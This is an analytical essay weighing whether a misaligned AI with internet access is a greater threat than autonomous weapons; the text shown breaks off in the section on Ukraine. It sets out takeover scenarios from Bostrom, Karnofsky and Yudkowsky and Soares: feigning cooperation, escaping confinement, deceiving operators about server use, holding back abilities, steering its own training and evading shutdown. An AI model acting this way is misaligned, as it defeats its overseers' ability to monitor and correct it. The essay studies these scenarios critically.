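# Whether a misaligned AI with internet access is a greater threat than autonomous weapons

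## The claim and what it compares

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a misaligned AI with internet access is a greater threat than autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves. An AI is misaligned if its goals conflict with people's goals. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in the institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* that a misaligned superhuman intelligence "needs no robotic body, merely an internet connection" to cause trouble. The institute is a think tank that has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm.

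He then listed what the connection might make possible, including beating the financial markets, manipulating leaders, and inventing weapons that no human understands. The system could pay people to do physical tasks or trick them into doing them.

### Where the line comes from

Newspapers often illustrated stories about AI risk with an armed metal robot. Tegmark saw three mistakes in that image: that the danger depends on machines becoming conscious, on their turning evil, and on their having bodies. His line about the internet connection addresses the third mistake and doesn't rank threats. On the same page, he mentions autonomous weapons only as one of the questions worth arguing about, alongside job automation.

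A longer page, the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, describes two ways in which AI could become dangerous. People may program it to do something devastating, as with weapons built to kill, or they may give it a good task that it carries out in a destructive way. The institute does not rank the two. In Physics Today's *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, a reviewer of Tegmark's book on AI likewise took from it a warning about misaligned goals and, in the next sentence, one about terrorists arming autonomous drones. So "a greater threat than autonomous weapons" goes beyond what Tegmark wrote, and his sentence could be true even if autonomous weapons were the greater threat.

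The myths page is undated, but its wording dates from August 2017 or earlier. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), which Knopf published that month, covers the same myths in its first chapter, in mostly the same sentences. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI August 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced an animated short by MinutePhysics that drew on the book, and the institute's longer page recommends a MinutePhysics video about superintelligent AI. The reading list under the myths includes talks from a 2017 conference. By February 2018 a blogger had copied the opening of the longer page in a post titled *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). This evidence suggests a date of about 2017, though an earlier first version is possible. Someone certainly revised the text at some point, because the median answer in the same 2015 poll of AI researchers is 2045 on the web page and 2055 in the book.

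The word "superhuman" limits Tegmark's claim to a kind of system that nobody had in 2017. It appears on the web page but not in the same sentence in the book. A few lines later, however, the book refers to a "super-intelligent and super-wealthy AI", and Tegmark defined superintelligence there as general intelligence far beyond the human level. In 2015 he had told the columnist David Pogue, for Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, that the things people worry about "don't exist" and might arrive in 20, 50 or 100 years. In Overcoming Bias' *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson questioned how such systems would arise. He objected that the book assumes some simple, undiscovered design that would let a computer become vastly more intelligent in general without first getting better at most particular tasks. Anyone who applies the line to the AI agents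 of 2026 is therefore making a bolder claim than Tegmark did, and needs separate evidence for it.

The 2015 interview also contains an early version of the argument, but without misalignment. In it, a superhuman AI obeys its owner, Tegmark or his company. It beats the stock market, out-patents everybody and persuades the public that Tegmark is wonderful, until he has power over the destiny of humanity without anyone having voted for him. *Life 3.0* opens with a similar story, in which a company secretly builds a superintelligent program called Prometheus and releases it onto the internet. *Life 3.0 Max Tegmark Book Review*, by Wyatt, says the program earns vast sums for its creators there. In both stories, the owners gain power through what the software can reach. Misalignment is a separate part of the argument, and a sceptic may accept that such reach brings power but doubt that the AI would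 be misaligned, or the reverse.

### The terms

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend. "Goal" here has the thin sense Tegmark gave it, in which a machine has a goal if that is the easiest way to explain its behaviour. His example was a heat-seeking missile. *Network access* is the ability to send messages, use accounts, make payments and run programs on remote computers over the internet. An AI agent with an email address, a payment card and a rented server has extensive network access, while a program that can only answer questions in a chat window has none.

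An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A drone doesn't qualify if a remote pilot picks the target. The Future of Life Institute's narrower definition covers only systems that use AI to identify, select and kill human targets. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles on its own would meet the first definition but not the institute's.

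*Catastrophe* here means harm on the scale of a million deaths or more. Human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over AI are named separately, the latter partly because it might not kill anyone at first.

### An agent against a class of equipment

These definitions describe different kinds of things, which makes the two threats hard to compare. A misaligned AI is an agent with its own goals, while autonomous weapons are equipment that people buy, store and order into action.

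This makes the two dangers hard to estimate. A misaligned AI is faulty by definition, because nobody intended it to have the goals it has. Judging how likely it is to do damage means guessing how often developers will fail to give their systems the intended goals, and what a faulty system could do before somebody stopped it. An autonomous weapon, however, can kill many people while working as designed. Its danger depends largely on which governments and armed groups own it and what they order, so estimating that danger largely means forecasting politics and war.

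The two categories can also overlap. The heat-seeking missile already has a goal in Tegmark's thin sense, but it isn't misaligned, because its makers chose that goal. A drone fleet commanded by a misaligned AI would belong to both categories. The distinction is unclear even without misalignment. The Future of Life Institute expects armies to make autonomous weapons extremely hard to switch off, so that enemies can't disable them, and thinks people could plausibly lose control of the situation as a result.

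A fair comparison also assumes the same level of AI capability on both sides. It sets present AI agents against present weapons, or superhuman software against the weapons of a world that has such software. Comparing an imagined superintelligence with today's drones decides the question before any evidence is considered. The institute makes part of this point when it says that autonomous weapons are dangerous even with narrow AI (systems that do one kind of task), and that the danger grows as AI becomes more intelligent and autonomous.

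### Four meanings of "greater threat"

Even with capability held fixed, a "greater" threat can mean one whose worst harm is more severe, more likely, sooner, or harder to undo. Tegmark's superhuman system could probably do worse harm, since humanity might permanently lose control to it, whereas the institute writes of mass casualties from autonomous weapons. The weapons are the nearer threat because they already exist. Likelihood is harder to judge, and most of the disagreement among informed people is about that.

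Deaths can't be undone in either case, but a country can rebuild after a war, and governments can scrap a weapon they regret. After a permanent loss of control to an AI, the people who would want to repair the damage would no longer be in charge.

Two people can thus agree on all the facts and still give opposite answers, because one is thinking of the worst case and the other of the next five years. Even a distant danger may need work now if the protection takes a long time to build. Tegmark argued that the safety problems of human-level AI might take decades to solve, so research should start well before anyone switches such a system on.

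The usual way to combine harm and likelihood is to multiply them. Take some invented numbers. Suppose autonomous weapons have a 50% chance of killing 100,000 people over some period. The expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 100,000 = 50,000. Now suppose that a misaligned AI could kill a billion people over the same period, with probability *p*. Its expected toll is *p* × 1,000,000,000, which exceeds 50,000 once

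*p* > 50,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.00005, or 0.005%.

That is one chance in 20,000. By this reasoning, a remote chance of a disaster can outweigh an even chance of a terrible war that does 10,000 times less harm. The break-even probability falls as the possible harm grows. *p* would have to exceed 5% if the AI could kill only a million people, but only about 0.0006% if it could kill eight billion, roughly everyone alive. Tegmark used similar reasoning when he compared safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably never burn down.

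The arithmetic is correct, but it is less conclusive than it seems. The answer in the example depends on whether the probability is 0.005% or 0.0005%, and nobody can tell these apart for an event without precedent. Anyone can also win the argument by assuming a bigger disaster, since a death toll ten times larger cuts the required probability to a tenth.

The sum also leaves out everything other than deaths in the chosen period, such as injuries, ruined economies, a surviving population that can no longer switch off the machines it lives alongside, and the generations who would never be born after an extinction. It treats the two dangers as separate, although a misaligned AI might kill people with autonomous weapons, and those deaths would then count toward both. Nor does it show how far spending or laws could reduce either risk, which a government with one budget would want to know early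 on.

### What a panel of experts estimated

Risk managers use much the same multiplication, and the hard part is estimating the probabilities. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries for their estimates. They used the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds in which panel members answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The results came out in June 2026.

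The list contained 24 risks, and each expert estimated the harm only from risks in their own field. For each risk, the expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, looking five years ahead. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably vast harm to something harder to measure, such as democracy or privacy. The experts did this twice, once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

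| Risk category | What it covers | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to develop or use weapons, including malware | 21.0% (95% interval 15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities | AI abilities such as deception, cyber-offence and self-proliferation, with harm through misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% (95% interval 16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
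| Misalignment | AI acting against human goals or values, especially those of its designers or users | about 17% | 9% |

Saeri and colleagues report a fall of eight percentage points to 9%, and adding the two gives the 17%. The figures for weapons and cyberattacks and for dangerous capabilities differ by half a point, far less than the width of either interval, so on this measure the panel did not clearly rate either risk above the other. All participants, whatever their field, were also asked separately to choose the three risks that worried them most, and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks while 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities.

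The table groups autonomous weapons with malware and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the panel gave no figure for autonomous weapons alone, so the table can't be used to compare them with misaligned AI. An expert who feared engineered pandemics but not autonomous weapons could have given the category the same score as an expert with the opposite view.

Threats involving computer networks are also split across several categories. A criminal who uses AI to break into a power company belongs under weapons and cyberattacks, while the AI's own skill at breaking in belongs under dangerous capabilities. Misalignment is the closest match to Tegmark's worry. Its lower figure is some evidence that specialists don't see misaligned AI as the most likely route to catastrophe within five years, but there is no figure for autonomous weapons to compare it with.

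The threshold also counts a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody as catastrophic, just as it does a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues asked for one rating across all kinds of harm, and they warn that some experts may have focused on a single kind, such as financial loss, because it was easier to quantify. The experts often seem to have had harms other than deaths in mind. With pragmatic efforts in place, the panel gave environmental harm from AI the same 12% as weapons and cyberattacks, and gave inequality and unemployment 11%. Probably few of them expected the power consumption of data centres to kill a million people by 2030.

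The estimates also depend on how severe an outcome must be to count. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, compared with the panel's 21%. Part of that gap may come from who answered, because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do, and some panel members had nominated themselves. Multiplying the 21% by a million deaths would give 210,000 expected deaths from weapons and cyberattacks, but that number would be meaningless because an unknown part of the 21% represents financial losses.

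## The case that an internet connection is enough

People who think an internet connection would be enough seldom set out their argument step by step. In order, its premises are these:

1. Much of what happens in the physical world begins with a message sent over a network, such as a payment, an order to a laboratory, an instruction to an employee or a command to a machine.
2. A capable enough AI could send such messages and get hold of what it needs to make them work. It could earn or steal money, persuade or blackmail people, break into computers and do research.
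3. It could run as many copies at the same time.
4. People would do the physical work that software can't do, because the AI paid, persuaded or deceived them.
5. Nobody would manage to shut down all the copies in time.

On this argument, an AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone or take permanent control without a robot body, and having one would add little. The argument does not address whether any AI would try.

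The premise about networks is the easiest to accept. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend it in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer, and they note that crime bosses have run their empires from prison. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5* extends the point to machinery. People already direct air traffic, operate factories and perform surgery remotely, and an AI could do the same "if provided with suitable actuators", meaning devices that turn a signal into movement.

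Both comparisons leave out the people and equipment already in place. A crime boss usually has a gang before he goes to prison, and a remote surgeon relies on a hospital that bought the robot and staffed the operating theatre. An AI would have to find or build the equivalent.

The argument also depends on a premise that gets less attention, which is that people could not shut the AI down. An AI that pays people, breaks into computers and copies itself is no threat to humanity if engineers can find the machines it runs on and switch them off.

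### From one superhuman mind to many ordinary ones

The early versions of the scenario require a far more capable AI than the later ones. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. It makes a breakthrough in biochemistry, emails orders for what it has designed to commercial laboratories, and finds one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into doing the last of the manual work. The product is a crude form of molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things from individual molecules), which the AI uses to make better machinery until it no longer needs human help. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take a week, or about 19,500 years of thinking time for the AI.

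He said this was just one example he had thought of, and that a smarter mind would probably find a better route. He suggested that the AI would work like a hacker who combines several small weaknesses to gain full control of a computer, and that it would try another path if one were blocked.

Yudkowsky also imagined an almost all-powerful AI as a way to find flaws in designs. He argued that designers should assume an AI will have absolute power, because if it would hurt people with that power, something is already wrong with it. This is sensible design advice, like planning a bridge for loads it will probably never carry, but it is not evidence that a real AI would have such power.

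The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more systematic in *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes their uses. The AI could use intelligence amplification to improve itself, strategizing to reach distant goals against opposition, and social manipulation to win support and help it escape human control. Hacking would get it hardware and money. The other two are technology research, including military technology, and economic productivity, which brings wealth. The AI needn't start with all six, since great skill at AI research might let it build the others.

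Bostrom's takeover has four phases:

- **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build an AI that gradually becomes useful for improving itself.
- **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI takes over most of that work, and its intelligence rises steeply.
- **Covert preparation.** It makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and gets out of any confinement.
- **Overt implementation.** It acts openly once it is too strong for anyone to stop.

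Network access matters most during covert preparation, when the AI is still weak enough to need secrecy. By then, self-improvement has already given it most of its abilities. Bostrom counted an ability as a superpower only if it exceeded that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI that surpassed everyone else combined at strategy, hacking and weapons research would very likely win a conflict, almost by definition. The dispute is mainly over whether any AI could become that capable.

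Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tried to make the case without assuming that the AI has superhuman ability. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he assumed an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. He also asked readers to suppose that, for some reason, people keep building such AIs with a shared aim of overthrowing humanity. By "defeat" he meant that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

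His AIs are vulnerable because most of the servers are in a few places, which people could attack or switch off. They therefore need property of their own, which he called an "AI headquarters". Human allies could rent it, so that on paper it would belong to people. Or the AIs could trick the company that runs them into thinking its servers are doing profitable work, while using them for something else. They use this base to earn money, recruit more people and develop weapons. AIs elsewhere mostly behave well until it is time to rebel.

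Karnofsky thought that running very few AIs as a precaution might not help much. He quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who described such a world as having "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could rent or steal a great deal of computing power, with little competition for it.

The main story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book again relies on a superhuman mind, though not all of the book's argument does. The story is about a fictional AI called Sable, and AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes much of the plot in notes to a video retelling. A company named Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 AI processors for sixteen hours to work on hard mathematics. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back because a proof would attract attention. It arranges its reasoning so that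 the next round of training will strengthen the tendencies it wants future versions to have. Later it breaks into Galvanic's systems and builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine, and a pandemic follows.

In the book, Sable is one mind spread across all those processors, "like 200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn". In AI in Context's video, Sable instead runs as many separate copies that reason in text, as current models do. AI in Context argues that the danger may not require any major breakthrough in how AI works. This more realistic Sable is also easier to catch, a drawback AI in Context doesn't discuss. Its copies have to coordinate by exchanging messages, and people may be able to read those messages.

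### The arithmetic of copies

Karnofsky's case depends on numbers, so he calculated how many copies a developer could run. He took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computation needed to train and to run an AI that could transform the economy. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. He assumed that training a human-level system takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If the developer then uses as much computation on running the system as it used on training,

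10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time.

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so

10¹⁶ ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸ years.

That is roughly 300 million years for one copy, or one year for 300 million copies. Karnofsky compared this with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. Three hundred million copies would equal 6% of that population and more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves.

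How many copies could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same machines could run 300 million copies. If it took three months, the machines must be four times as fast, so they could run about 1.2 billion copies, but in three months they would use as much computation as the slower machines use in a year. Both numbers are huge because training a model takes far more computation than running it.

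The inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power given by the central estimate in Cotra's report. Using the central estimate with the same training run would cut the number of copies to about 30 million. He says that the report's central assumptions taken together would give more copies than his, presumably because they also assume that training takes much more computing power. An AI that reached human level only by working through every task at great length would need more computing power to run, and the number of copies would fall in proportion. But even if his estimate were 100 times too high, there would still be three million full-time workers able to work day and night.

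Karnofsky also thought the number of copies could quickly grow to billions. He expected the copies to earn money to pay for more hardware, and to find ways of running more copies on the hardware they already had.

Actual numbers are much smaller. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at a time on its most-used internal research platform. Karnofsky's 300 million is 10,000 times as many. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's figure covers only one internal platform and leaves out the copies that serve its customers. But Karnofsky's copies can each do anything a skilled remote worker can, and the number of agents doesn't show whether Anthropic's can. Still, 30,000 agents are as many workers as a large company employs, so the idea that one developer can run a model as a workforce is no longer speculative.

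The calculation covers only copies that a company runs on its own machines. An AI that escaped would begin with whatever computing power it could steal or rent, perhaps enough for a handful of copies. The company's 300 million copies would become a threat only if they shared the wrong goal and acted on it together. That could happen, since copies of one model have the same training and probably the same flaws. But the company could cut off their electricity, unless the AIs had deceived it or it could no longer do without them.

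### Which steps need superhuman ability

Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI ability. The steps in the internet argument also depend on ability. Most have a modest version that many copies of a human-level AI could carry out and an ambitious version that would take a superhuman one.

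| Step | Within reach of many human-level copies | Probably needs superhuman ability |
|---|---|---|
| Getting money | Paid remote work, trading, fraud | Beating the financial markets as a whole |
| Persuading people | Recruiting some helpers among millions of contacts | Winning over a particular head of state or general |
| Breaking into computers | Poorly defended systems | Control of most equipment worldwide while skilled defenders resist |
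| Research | Faster progress where more researchers help | A new technology in a week that no army can counter |
| Avoiding shutdown | Hiding on rented servers with human help | Staying hidden from a worldwide search |

The modest versions are plausible because people already do these things. Fraudsters steal large sums from strangers they never meet, and extremist groups recruit online. A million human-level copies could attempt the same on a larger scale. Persuasion especially benefits from scale, because a recruiter who persuades only one person in 10,000 still gains a helper.

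Yudkowsky and Soares offer real cases as early signs. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a language model with an account on X asked its audience for money to rent a server, and came to hold more than $50 million in donated cryptocurrency. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model, which often flattered people, many users demanded it back. A language model also drew hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that did not exist.

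These cases show that people will give money, loyalty and time to software, or because of it. They are weaker evidence that an AI could carry out a plan. The donors knew they were funding a chatbot, which is very different from secretly hiring accomplices, and the parade was a mistake. Research measuring how persuasive AI is and how well it breaks into computers is separate evidence.

Running more copies of an AI speeds up some kinds of research more than others. Copies can search different programs for flaws at the same time, but they can't make a slow chemical reaction finish sooner. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI has 19,500 years to think but still needs a week of real time because it has to wait for laboratories and couriers. More thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, perhaps greatly, but only a superhuman mind could plausibly reduce it to almost none.

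The human-level version of the argument is weakest on whether the AIs could avoid being shut down. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would keep one another in check. He replies that a balance of power won't help if the AIs have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate with one another. Copies of one model might well do so. It is less clear why systems from rival companies would, since an AI with strange goals would have reason to fear an AI with different strange goals, and might do better by reporting the plot. If the rest of the world's AIs side with their owners, the rebelling AIs no longer outnumber the people and machines looking for them.

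Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident. They think that even an AI at the level of a "moderately genius human" would beat humanity, since it could copy itself immediately, think faster and never rest. According to AI Frontiers, they compare the contest to a game against the chess program Stockfish. People can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves.

As the comparison with Stockfish shows, not knowing how an AI would win is no reason to think it would lose. But Stockfish starts with the same pieces as its opponent, who can't look at its plans or unplug it. An AI at the level of a clever person would start without property, weapons or legal standing in a world that humans control. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves several questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. That seems right for an AI of roughly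 human ability. Confidence that the AI would win is easier to defend if it far exceeds all of humanity, but then the argument depends on its superhuman ability and hardly at all on the number of copies.

### Does intelligence give control?

All these scenarios assume that greater intelligence brings greater power. Tegmark summed this up on the Future of Life Institute's page as "Intelligence enables control". He argued that people control tigers by being smarter, so they might lose control if they are no longer the smartest on the planet.

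The analogy fails for a single person. Someone alone and unarmed in a forest with a tiger is in serious trouble, however clever they are. They may know what a rifle is, but to make one they would need a mine, a furnace and chemistry that other people worked out. A group does better because its members can take turns keeping watch, dig a pit and teach their children what worked. Even so, a village with spears can do little more than keep tigers away. People gained real control over tigers with guns, fences, roads and zoos, and with governments that could pay for them, while human brains barely changed.

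Yudkowsky's 2008 version of the analogy has the same gap. He compared people facing a superhuman AI to a wolf that can't understand how a gun works, but no single human mind produced the gun either.

The cleverest people don't usually end up in charge either. The US government, not the physicists who designed the first nuclear weapons, decided where to use them, because it owned the bombs and commanded the aircraft.

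An AI would be better placed than the person in the forest. It starts with a large part of what humanity has written down, so it doesn't have to rediscover chemistry, and it can become a group within minutes by copying itself. The mines, factories, police forces and courts would still belong to people. The internet connection matters so much to the argument because it lets the AI order from some of these and deceive others.

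The tigers were also in a worse position than humanity would be. People never needed tigers' help to build a fence, but an AI would need human workers, at least at first. Tigers could not notice that people were planning against them, and they had no way to switch people off. Intelligence enables control when it comes with tools and institutions, but an AI would have to get these from the people it was trying to defeat. Nobody knows whether a far greater intelligence could make up for lacking them, because nobody has ever seen one try.

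### What the connection permits

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept the core of the internet argument when they reply to the objection that AI has no body. They argue that a robot body is one channel of influence among several, including software, communication networks, organisations and human operators. But they add that the physical consequences depend on which actions the system's interfaces permit and how people constrain those actions. These can differ greatly from one internet connection to another.

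Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its purchasing system. Even with the same model and the same connection, the harm the agent could do depends on its permissions. If it can only draft orders for a manager to approve, it can cause harm by misleading the manager. If it can place orders of up to $500 by itself, it can waste money quickly but would struggle to equip a laboratory. If it has no spending limit and is allowed to open new supplier accounts, it could do most of what the scenarios require at this stage.

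Sienicki and Sienicki express the general point as a formula for effective power:

*P* = *F*(*c*, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

Here *c* stands for the system's cognitive capabilities, *a* for its autonomy, *r* for the resources it can use, *d* for the authority people have delegated to it, and *k* for its coordination and links with other systems. The last term, *η*, covers the system's surroundings, including institutions and safeguards. Because *F* is unspecified, the formula can't predict anything. It is useful as a list of what the phrase "merely an internet connection" leaves out, since intelligence is only one of the terms.

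Early experiments with tool use, such as Toolformer, which trained a language model to use other software, showed that models can act through interfaces under test conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that these experiments don't show that a model could reliably operate critical infrastructure. They grant that a system needn't outperform people at everything to become dangerous, but they see no demonstration that current or moderately capable systems could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

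Sienicki and Sienicki note that limits on a system's permissions can fail without any technical escape, because operators often grant broad access when it makes the system more useful. The person who must approve each action may lack the time or knowledge to judge it. A system can also have more access than anyone intended, as when an agent that should only read a database has a password that lets it change the records.

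Yudkowsky and Soares would probably add that a smart enough AI would get around its permissions by hacking or by persuading whoever grants them. They may well be right about a superhuman mind. But permissions still determine much of what the agents of 2026 can do, so the strength of the internet argument today depends largely on how far those agents can extend their access by breaking into computers.

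## The case that autonomous weapons are the greater danger

An autonomous weapon can do its damage while working as its owner intends, so the case that it is dangerous does not need most of the assumptions made about a misaligned AI with internet access. The AI does not have to have the wrong goals, hide them from its developers, earn money or recruit helpers, because a government or an armed group sets the goal, pays for the equipment and gives the order.

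People who think autonomous weapons are the greater danger also argue that armies already have them, and that a few people could one day launch enough of them to kill much of a city. There is good evidence that armies have them. Experts have argued since 2017 about whether a few people could carry out such an attack, which would be in the same class as the worst things people fear from a misaligned AI.

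### The open letter and the film

In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), AI researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which they expected to be feasible "within years, not decades". They argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons such as armed quadcopters need no raw materials that are expensive or hard to obtain. If one major power pressed ahead, they argued, others would follow, and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", mass-produced by every significant army and sold on the black market to terrorists, dictators and warlords.

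A rifle needs a person to fire it, so a warlord with 10,000 Kalashnikovs still has to find 10,000 people willing to shoot. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, built his case on the fact that autonomous weapons don't have this limit. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he told Crowder (2017) that once people hand the ability to kill to a machine, "you can have as much death as you want". He compared this to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same task for each of them, and adding capacity only requires more hardware.

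Russell (2022), in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and since none needs a supervisor, all could set off at once. He thinks such weapons would become cheap, scalable and selective weapons of mass destruction. A swarm could kill all the men and boys aged 12 to 60 in a city, or all the members of an ethnic group, and leave the buildings standing. A war could also grow from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without anyone crossing a line as obvious as the use of a nuclear bomb.

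Early campaigners mostly warned that autonomous weapons would shoot civilians by mistake. Russell came to see this as a strategic error, because he worries most about weapons that work, even imperfectly. He points out that a self-driving car has to avoid mistakes, but an army would accept a weapon that succeeds 80% of the time, and could send three at each target.

Russell also initiated the film *Slaughterbots*, which the Future of Life Institute funded and which was first shown at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in November 2017. In the film, the head of a fictional arms company shows an audience a tiny drone that recognises faces, dodges, and blasts a hole in a mannequin's skull. Unknown attackers then use such drones to kill members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. The drones are computer-generated, but many of Russell's colleagues thought the sales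 pitch was real. The Russian ambassador complained that the meeting was discussing science fiction and that no such weapon could exist for another 25 or 30 years.

Some of the film's physical claims can be tested, though the film itself is not evidence that the attack would work. In 2018, a Swiss government drone centre fired a three-gram shaped charge at a model head and concluded that the victim would have very little chance of surviving. Russell told Crowder that the rest was engineering and required no research breakthroughs. He guessed that a wartime crash programme could produce the weapon in less than two years, though no such programme is publicly known to have been run.

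### How the deaths would scale

The claim about scale is easier to judge with numbers. The ones here are illustrative, and only one of them comes from a real war. Suppose that an attacker launches *N* devices at a city, that a share *s* of them reach a person, and that each arrival causes *k* deaths on average. Then

deaths = *N* × *s* × *k*.

Let *N* be 100,000. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, writes that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets, so let *s* be 25%. If half of the arrivals kill someone, the toll is

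100,000 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 12,500 deaths.

Autonomy would reduce the number of people needed to launch the attack. If pilots flew the drones remotely and each managed ten flights a day, a one-day attack would take 10,000 pilots. If the drones were autonomous and one person could release 10,000 of them, it would take ten people. Each pilot would cause 1.25 deaths on average, while each person releasing autonomous drones would cause 1,250. The weapons are equally deadly in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of drones per person.

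| Illustrative case | Devices | Share that reach a person | Deaths per arrival | Deaths | Remote pilots needed | People needed if autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100,000 | 25% | 0.5 | 12,500 | 10,000 | 10 |
| No defences | 100,000 | 100% | 0.5 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| No defences, and every arrival kills | 100,000 | 100% | 1 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| A hundred times as many devices | 10,000,000 | 25% | 0.5 | 1,250,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
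| The same, with very good defences | 10,000,000 | 0.25% | 0.5 | 12,500 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Doubling any of the three figures in the formula doubles the deaths, so which one matters most depends on how far each could realistically change. The share that arrives can't exceed 100%, and a small charge will seldom kill many people at once, so perfecting the weapon raises the toll in the starting case only eightfold. The number of devices, however, could plausibly be a thousand or ten million. An attack could therefore kill a million people only by using a very large number of devices, eight million if the other two figures keep their starting values.

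The share of devices that reach their targets matters as much as the number produced. Defences that stop all but one device in 400 would cancel a hundredfold increase in production, as the last row shows. This is why the experts have argued mostly about mass production and countermeasures, and much less about how clever the drones are.

The formula is too simple in at least two ways. It treats the ten-millionth device as if it were as deadly as the first, although by then many people would be indoors and some devices would chase the same victims. It also leaves out indirect deaths. Choussat argues that the greater harm would come after the first attack, when surviving drones kept people from food and medical help for weeks. That could push deaths per arrival above one if the drones kept working and nobody cleared them away.

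Russell's idea of sending three weapons to each target needs a similar correction, because the weapons may not fail independently. If they did, and each had an 80% chance of success, all three would fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so the target would escape less than 1% of the time. At 25% each, the three together would succeed about 58% of the time. But a steel net or a fault in the recognition software would probably stop all three, in which case the second and third add very little.

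### What armies have used so far

Weapons that can pick their own targets are not new. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed systems able to engage targets without a human operator. Dozens of countries have ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own. Nobody in this debate is much troubled by those guns, because they fire at missiles. The relevant evidence is about weapons used against people, and there is far less of it.

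The usual first example is Libya, where, according to a 2021 UN report cited by Russell, Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. The Kargu-2 is about the size of a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosive. Russell says the drones did this autonomously, while Maas and colleagues say only that the report suggested it. The words "remotely engaged" would also fit a drone with a distant pilot, so Libya is only a possible first case. Russell objects that somebody deliberately attacked soldiers in full retreat, which was not a case of mistaken identity whether or not the drones were autonomous.

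The war in Ukraine has produced much better evidence, but people often describe three quite different arrangements there as "AI drones".

Most of the small attack drones on both sides are deadly but are not autonomous weapons. Human pilots steer them by video, over a radio link or through a thin fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone.

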